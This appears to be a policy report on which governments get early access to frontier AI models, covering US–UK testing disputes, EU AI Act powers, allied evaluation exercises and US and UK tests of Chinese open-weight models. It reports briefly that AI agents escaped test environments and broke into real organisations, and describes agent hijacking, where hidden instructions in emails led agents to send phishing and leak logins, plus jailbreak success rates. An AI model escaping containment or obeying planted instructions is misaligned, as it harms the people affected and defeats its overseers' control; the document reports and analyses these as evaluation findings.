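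Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model. It said it was coordinating with the US government to add others in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. This wording suggests that Washington had a say in who got the model, but does not establish that Washington told Anthropic to leave out the British.

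The July incident, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during a British test, may also explain why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations. UK AISI could not have fully tested Mythos 5.1 anyway, because its own pause on its riskiest cyber tests was still in force.

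That cannot be the whole explanation, because the institute was still testing new models. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. The institute could evidently still handle a model with dangerous cyber skills. Anthropic may have been both wary of external cyber tests and reluctant to provoke the government that had shut down its two best models in June.

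### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The evidence for the request therefore comes from three unnamed people.

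On 22 September, Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models too. By the time of Kelly's report, they were on the market and the institute could use them like any other customer. It would still have missed the chance to report a fault before launch, and an ordinary account does not come with reduced safeguards.

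The date of the request is an important unknown. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But that model came out on September 1, so a request that affected its release must have arrived by then. If OpenAI received the request at the same time, it either let UK AISI test Astra despite the request or already had American approval. If the request came after September 1, it does not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1.

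### "Our policy with every new frontier model"

The senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The record of the year's main releases only partly supports that claim about policy.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Yes |
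| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

If the official meant that Britain has to wait until a model is on sale, the statement is false. Astra and Fable 5 were exceptions in the same summer. Both governments reviewed Fable 5 before release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

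The official may instead have meant that American testers go first and the British follow. Astra's testing would fit this rule if the Americans had finished before OpenAI gave the model to UK AISI. OpenAI had shown its GPT-5.6 models to the US government before their limited release in June, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later launches. But this reading is unproven, because no public record shows when each government received Astra.

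Even then, a policy of giving Americans priority would have to be recent, because the two institutes tested models side by side in 2024. Such a policy fits better with events from June 2026 onwards, when the US government began to influence who received the strongest models first.

The testing framework required by the June order is the document most likely to contain a written rule on whether American testers go first. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that officials had finished it but had not disclosed its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft in late July, so they may know what it says, but outsiders have only one sentence from an anonymous source to go on.

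### The case for American review first

If American agencies get a model that can find unknown software flaws a few weeks before anyone else, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The officials quoted by Axios in June and by Politico in September gave this reason. Each additional holder of an unreleased model also adds some risk of theft or accident, and the July incident had shown that a British test could go badly wrong. That incident is not among the reported explanations for the September request, though it would have been a stronger argument than the companies' nationality.

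Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, wrote on LinkedIn that the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was "just the start of what is to come". In McBride's view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models can then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. However, institutes without legal powers are poorly placed to govern that technology.

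The security argument supports keeping a powerful model from the general public for a while, but it is weaker as a reason to exclude a small team of government specialists whose remote access the developer can cut at any time. The June directive also worked against its stated purpose, because the shutdown took the models away from American defenders too. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the directive, partly because it hampered efforts to find and fix software flaws.

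### What an ally loses

Cutting foreign access most directly removes a second set of testers. Without them, any weakness in Mythos 5.1 like the one UK AISI had found in Fable 5 would have been released with the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. UK AISI's much larger budget supports his claim about capacity. The loss of testing would also affect American users, who rely on the same safeguards.

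Britain also loses time to prepare. If a new model makes it easier to break into hospital networks, early tests let the government warn hospitals before attackers can buy the model. An American agency that tested the model might find a flaw in widely used software, and the repair would eventually reach British users, but the agency would not look for badly configured computers in a British hospital. Chatham House argues more broadly that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that allies would need in a crisis.

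In June there was no top tier for close allies. The controls covered Britain along with every other foreign country, including those in the European Union, which also casts doubt on the idea that a close alliance guarantees early access. New Statesman (2026) describes a forecast, *Europe 2031*, in which Britain does get into a top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

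Both governments could get most of what they want by testing a model at the same time, as they did in 2024. A strict order of priority could also work, but only if the developer delays its launch until the second tester has finished. The American review alone can take up to 30 days, and UK AISI's most thorough tests need several weeks more. A company with a competitor close behind is unlikely to wait that long, so the second tester often tests a model that is already on sale.

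### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. Reuters, whose version of the story ran in The Straits Times, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It may have been longer, since counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days.

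UK AISI later regained access. By 23 October it had published results on both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November. The Next Web had proposed judging the September decision by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. Opus 5.5 reportedly did not, but Mythos 5.2 did, which suggests a temporary policy more than a one-off decision.

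Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher also writes that it restored access to Google DeepMind's models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the request did cover Google DeepMind, it conflicted with the priority access the company had promised Britain in December 2025.

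Lobbying alone may explain the reversal, but there are other possible reasons. Reuters saw it as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety, and two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. American agencies may also have finished their reviews, in which case the policy the official described could still be in force and Britain got the models because its turn had come. The two governments still disagreed on wider policy, with Britain wanting common international standards and Trump wanting developers largely to police themselves.

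Neither the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 technology agreement guaranteed British access, so the White House could interrupt it without breaking any published promise. The University of Surrey has proposed that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. An administration could still break such a guarantee, but it would have to do so openly, whereas in September the White House needed only to ask two companies privately.

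## Access for the European Union and other allied governments

Britain gets most American models early but has no legal right to them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission examine the most capable models on the European market and fine companies that refuse, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5 until three months after its launch. Most other allies seem to have neither a comparable law nor early access.

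### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

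The office normally begins by requiring information from the developer under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. In both cases it can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission, unlike UK AISI, can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk or, in the last resort, to withdraw the model from the European market.

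The Act's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of them can alert the office about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, run an evaluation and ask for changes. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how a developer must provide access and how the Commission chooses its experts.

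*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's system with the American executive order of June 2026. The EU's powers are set out in a published law, so a company can find out what the EU may ask of it and challenge a request that exceeds those powers. The US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it wants to see first.

The AI Office's weakness is its limited capacity to evaluate models. The responsible unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, while UK AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but they would need time to learn a model that the developer's other testers had already studied for weeks.

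### Before or after release

The Act's duties apply to models that a developer has placed on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, so the AI Office cannot ordinarily require a developer to submit an unreleased model for testing. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The office may well know that a model is coming, then, but the notification does not give it a copy to test.

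The exemption also creates a gap for models on restricted release. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations in September 2026, it had arguably not placed the model on the European market. A company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could keep its most dangerous model out of Europe, but Europeans would still be exposed to attacks by anyone who misused the model from elsewhere.

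The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly makes up for the lack of early testing. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by around the time of release. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

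The Commission therefore receives reports under the Code of tests that others ran, and the quality of those tests depends on what the developer let the testers do. RUSI points out that the Code asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. A week of ordinary API use could satisfy that wording, as could access to a helpful-only model and its full reasoning.

### The negotiations over Mythos

The EU's best-known attempt to get a restricted American model concerned its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The attempt began in spring 2026, before the Commission could enforce the Act, and did not rely on its enforcement powers.

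According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, when the US export-control directive of 12 June cut off all foreigners. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the Commission's response. The EU had probably been promised access but not yet given it. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch news agency story, says that Anthropic had agreed to the access three months before ENISA received it in September.

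On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French technology site BDM, reports five months of negotiation, which would put the start in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

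The American directive accounts for only a small part of that delay. It lasted 18 days, and ENISA waited another ten weeks after it ended. Nieuws.nl reports that the two sides spent the summer negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. The US government may still have added to the delay, because Anthropic was coordinating with it over which foreign organisations could have Mythos 5. But a disagreement about terms would have caused some delay even without the directive.

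By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release either, so Britain's closer relationship with Anthropic made little difference in this case.

OpenAI gave ENISA access more quickly than Anthropic did. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Astra came out on 3 September, so ENISA received it within a week of release, and possibly before.

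RUSI says that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which may explain the EU's slower access. The AI Office can fine companies, whereas UK AISI has no power to punish them and is therefore a less risky partner. This explanation fits the AI Office better than ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, although a company might expect the two to share what they learn. ENISA also had less to offer Anthropic. UK AISI had been finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards since 2024, whereas ENISA was a new partner that wanted to study how well Mythos finds flaws in computer systems. That research is useful for defending European networks but does less to improve Anthropic's product.

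### The first use of the new powers

The AI Office first used its powers after AI agents broke out of tests and into real organisations in summer 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

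Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission could learn from the answers on external evaluation which outside testers had access to each model, and for how long. Inadequate answers are also one of the legal grounds for a stronger measure, an evaluation under Article 92.

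Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had reported similar doubts among legal experts in September. The Commission could plausibly reply that the incidents involved OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, and that a developer's duty to manage the risks of a model on the market does not obviously lapse when the developer tests it. It could also reply that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, the companies had meant to keep their agents in closed environments, so a court might not count an accidental escape as a real-world test.

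If the lawyers are right, the EU gains the power to examine a model only after the period when British testing has been most useful. The dispute may soon become formal. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the companies' replies and could open investigations that month.

### The International Network

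Allies without early access could rely on tests by a government that has it. They would have to trust one another's methods, and a group of government institutes has been working on that since 2024.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. It also describes the work better, since the network compares methods of measurement and does not decide whether models are safe.

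Its first joint exercise took place in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that required no access agreement. The institutes chose three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so that a model can be caught inventing one.
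- MMMLU, a set of knowledge questions in 14 languages.

The institutes knew that the first two tests were too easy to distinguish between strong models. They wanted to learn whether three governments testing the same model would get the same result, and at first their results differed.

On GSM8K, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. All three institutes had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. Staff shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. A correct solution counts as a mistake if the software extracts the wrong part of the text or cuts the model off before it states its answer.

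After the repairs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, although the model had not changed. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the increase equals about 83 questions. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States is about twice its standard error and could be due to chance or to the choice of examples.

The institutes wrote their SQuAD2.0 prompts differently to see how much this would affect the results. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer it includes). If the correct answer is two words long and the model gives those two words plus two wrong ones, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

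| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's. As described, the British and Singaporean set-ups differ only in the four examples, which may explain most of the 4.2-point gap between their scores. All the scores are correct, but they reflect different amounts of work on elicitation.

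Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the testers had given it reasoning examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members of the Network concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests. A large network has an advantage in this work because neither Britain nor the United States can easily check how well a model's safeguards work in Korean or Swahili.

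These results are a problem for any ally that hopes to rely on someone else's test. If three cooperating institutes can differ by nine points on an easy public benchmark, a government that receives only a score from a confidential test cannot tell what the score means. It would also need the prompts, the software settings and preferably the transcripts. The institutes suggested agreeing on methods before a test begins.

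### Later exercises

In the Network's next exercise, in February 2025, institutes tested two open-weight models, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages including Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would reveal private information or help with crime, and whether they could be jailbroken. The strength of the safeguards varied by language. So did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers, which is why human speakers also checked the answers.

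In July 2025 the Network tested AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks, using both open-weight and closed models. The participants again concentrated on methods and did not try to rank the models. The United States, whose companies make most frontier models, had helped lead the Network's first exercise, but it is not among the nine participating members listed in the reports on the next two.

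### Which allies have tested unreleased models

Apart from the United States, Britain seems to be the only member of the Network that has regularly tested American models before release. There is no clear public case of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or France doing so, nor of India, which founded an institute in 2025 and was not an original member. Some may have run tests privately. Japan has perhaps come closest to the British arrangement. Its institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to cooperate on evaluation, but such an agreement does not amount to early access.

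Developers have little reason to give more governments access before release, since each new tester takes up engineers' time in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest. If Britain and the United States have already looked for the main dangers, a third country's institute has to offer something they lack, such as knowledge of a language or of its own country's infrastructure. Canada and France have their own frontier companies, Cohere and Mistral, whose models they could examine without asking a foreign developer for access.

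Allies have also tried to negotiate as a group. Chatham House reports attempts at the June 2026 G7 summit to arrange a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. The scheme would have suited its members, but Chatham House warned that it would increase other countries' fears of being left with weaker defences. RUSI says that European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the summit, but the talks were inconclusive.

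Governments that cannot rely on access to closed models can turn to open-weight models, which nobody can take away. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. However, a government that tests an open-weight model learns little about the closed American models that its citizens and their attackers may be using.

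### The Paris Call

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The declaration governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November was much weaker.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl and elsewhere, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that shares models early only with Britain and the United States could sign the declaration without changing its practices. The declaration does not require outside testing before release, and it does not specify how much access evaluators should get or whether a foreign government counts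 as a qualified independent evaluator.

Its promises on results are more useful to governments without access. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and tools. They also recognise the Network's role in making results comparable. Publishing institutes' test settings along with their scores would address the main problem the 2024 exercise exposed. But the declaration has no deadlines, and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

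The list of signatories changed as more governments joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere are among the companies on both lists. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the Canadian list. South Korea, Singapore, India and the European Commission are on neither list.

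The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so the United States was not excluded. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to support outside evaluation, but the US government has not promised to let foreigners carry it out. No Chinese developer has made either promise.

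## American and British tests of Chinese open-weight models

If a developer has published a model's weights, a rival government can test the model without asking permission. Three leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), publish their models' weights, and CAISI has tested models from all three since 2025. UK AISI has tested some of the same models, in one case jointly with CAISI.

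CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of the procedure. Staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, using the settings Z.ai recommends to all users. To check that they had set the model up correctly, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and got matching results.

CAISI could use its private tests because Z.ai never saw the questions. It could also publish the scores under the company's name because it did not depend on Z.ai for access. UK AISI depends on American companies for access, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* left their names out of the safeguard results.

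### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

The series began on 30 September 2025 with a report on DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

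*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight, so CAISI had to reach the other three over a network connection.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

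The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents using V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the American agents never did.

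R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

To test for political bias, CAISI checked the models' answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. A later test suggests that such results depend heavily on language. When CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese in November 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points, a share similar to R1-0528's. Its answers matched 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

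### "American vs. adversary AI"

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the DeepSeek report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI dominated, that DeepSeek trailed far behind, and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The scores support this description only in some subjects. CAISI repeated many of them in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

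| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
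| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 was more than 33 points behind GPT-5 on Cybench but less than one point behind on MMLU-Pro. It beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and it beat gpt-oss, the American model that anyone can download, on four of these six tests. Lutnick's warning about foreign AI is also awkward for allies such as Britain, where American models are foreign.

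CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, criticized CAISI's cost comparison for using the prices companies charge for API access, although DeepSeek's users can run the models on their own computers. It added that DeepSeek had recently released newer models at less than half the price. The first objection has some merit, but running a large model yourself requires expensive hardware. The second is a little unfair, because CAISI could hardly have tested models that came out only weeks before its report. Still, findings about price go out of date quickly. By spring 2026, CAISI itself found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

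In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and the Chinese models with no added filters, as someone hosting them privately would run them. It warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the jailbreak figures of 94% and 8% compare a model without added filters to products that have them. That comparison is sensible for a business choosing between downloading DeepSeek and paying for GPT-5, but poor for judging which company trained its model more carefully.

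There are also reasons to question the centre's motives. NIST says the centre's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The centre's reports on Chinese models contain market intelligence alongside the safety results. The DeepSeek report includes download counts, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and the GLM-5.2 assessment gives Z.ai's revenue and market value. Z.ai's market value is irrelevant to safety, but downloads matter because a model that attackers can easily hijack does more harm if many people use it.

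American trade policy has clearly influenced which models CAISI tests and what it asks about them. There is less evidence that it has distorted the scores. CAISI has published several results favorable to Chinese companies, including its finding on V4 Pro's cost. Less than a year after DeepSeek's poor results, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. This suggests that the weakness depended on how much work a developer had put into security, rather than on anything common to Chinese models.

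In its main analysis of the same companies' models, UK AISI compares "open" with "closed" models and never mentions China. It asks what happens when a developer gives up control of a dangerous model, a question that would apply equally to an American company that published one.

### How to measure a lag in months

In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

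The calculation uses item response theory, a method from school testing in which examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student:

1. It collects the results of 35 models on the tasks in 16 benchmarks.
2. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
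3. It finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the actual results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
4. It converts each ability to a score on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.
5. It plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line for each country through the models that set a national record.

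The lag is the horizontal distance on that chart, meaning how much earlier American models reached the same score.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. If American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or just under 60 a month, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals only about two weeks of their progress.

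The choice of tests matters far more than that, as these results from the evaluation show (in percent).

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
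| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's science and mathematics scores support this: V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was one point behind it on GPQA. But it fell well behind on hacking, puzzles and PortBench, so its estimated lag is two months or eight, depending on the tests used.

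CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst. But any list reflects a judgement about which abilities matter. Three of the nine current benchmarks cover mathematics, and one, a set of puzzles, covers abstract reasoning. Because the subjects count equally, the puzzles have as much weight as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

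DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is not. GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so the wider gap on PortBench is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model on public test questions. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones better.

The method also treats ability as a single quantity, so a better model should be better at everything. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but 14 points behind it in hacking. A single score hides this difference, although the hacking result matters most to a security agency.

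### Why the British figure is smaller

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI measured only hacking and used a simpler method. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, found the closed model with the most similar success rate, and counted the months between the two models' release dates. It made the same comparison using The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which it had tested Mythos Preview. The CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 below come from the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged closest to it.

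| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | None (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
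| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two institutes agreed closely when they tested the same model on the same subject, and both matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between "eight months" and "four to seven" arises because the first figure is an average over five subjects for one company's model, while the second comes from cyber results that include another company's newer and better model.

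The British headline finding also slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated networks, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier when it came out. V4 Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. UK AISI treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

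CAISI's two overall figures, eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, are not quite comparable. CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, out of the GLM-5.2 assessment, so part of the drop in China's measured lag between April and June may come from the change of tests.

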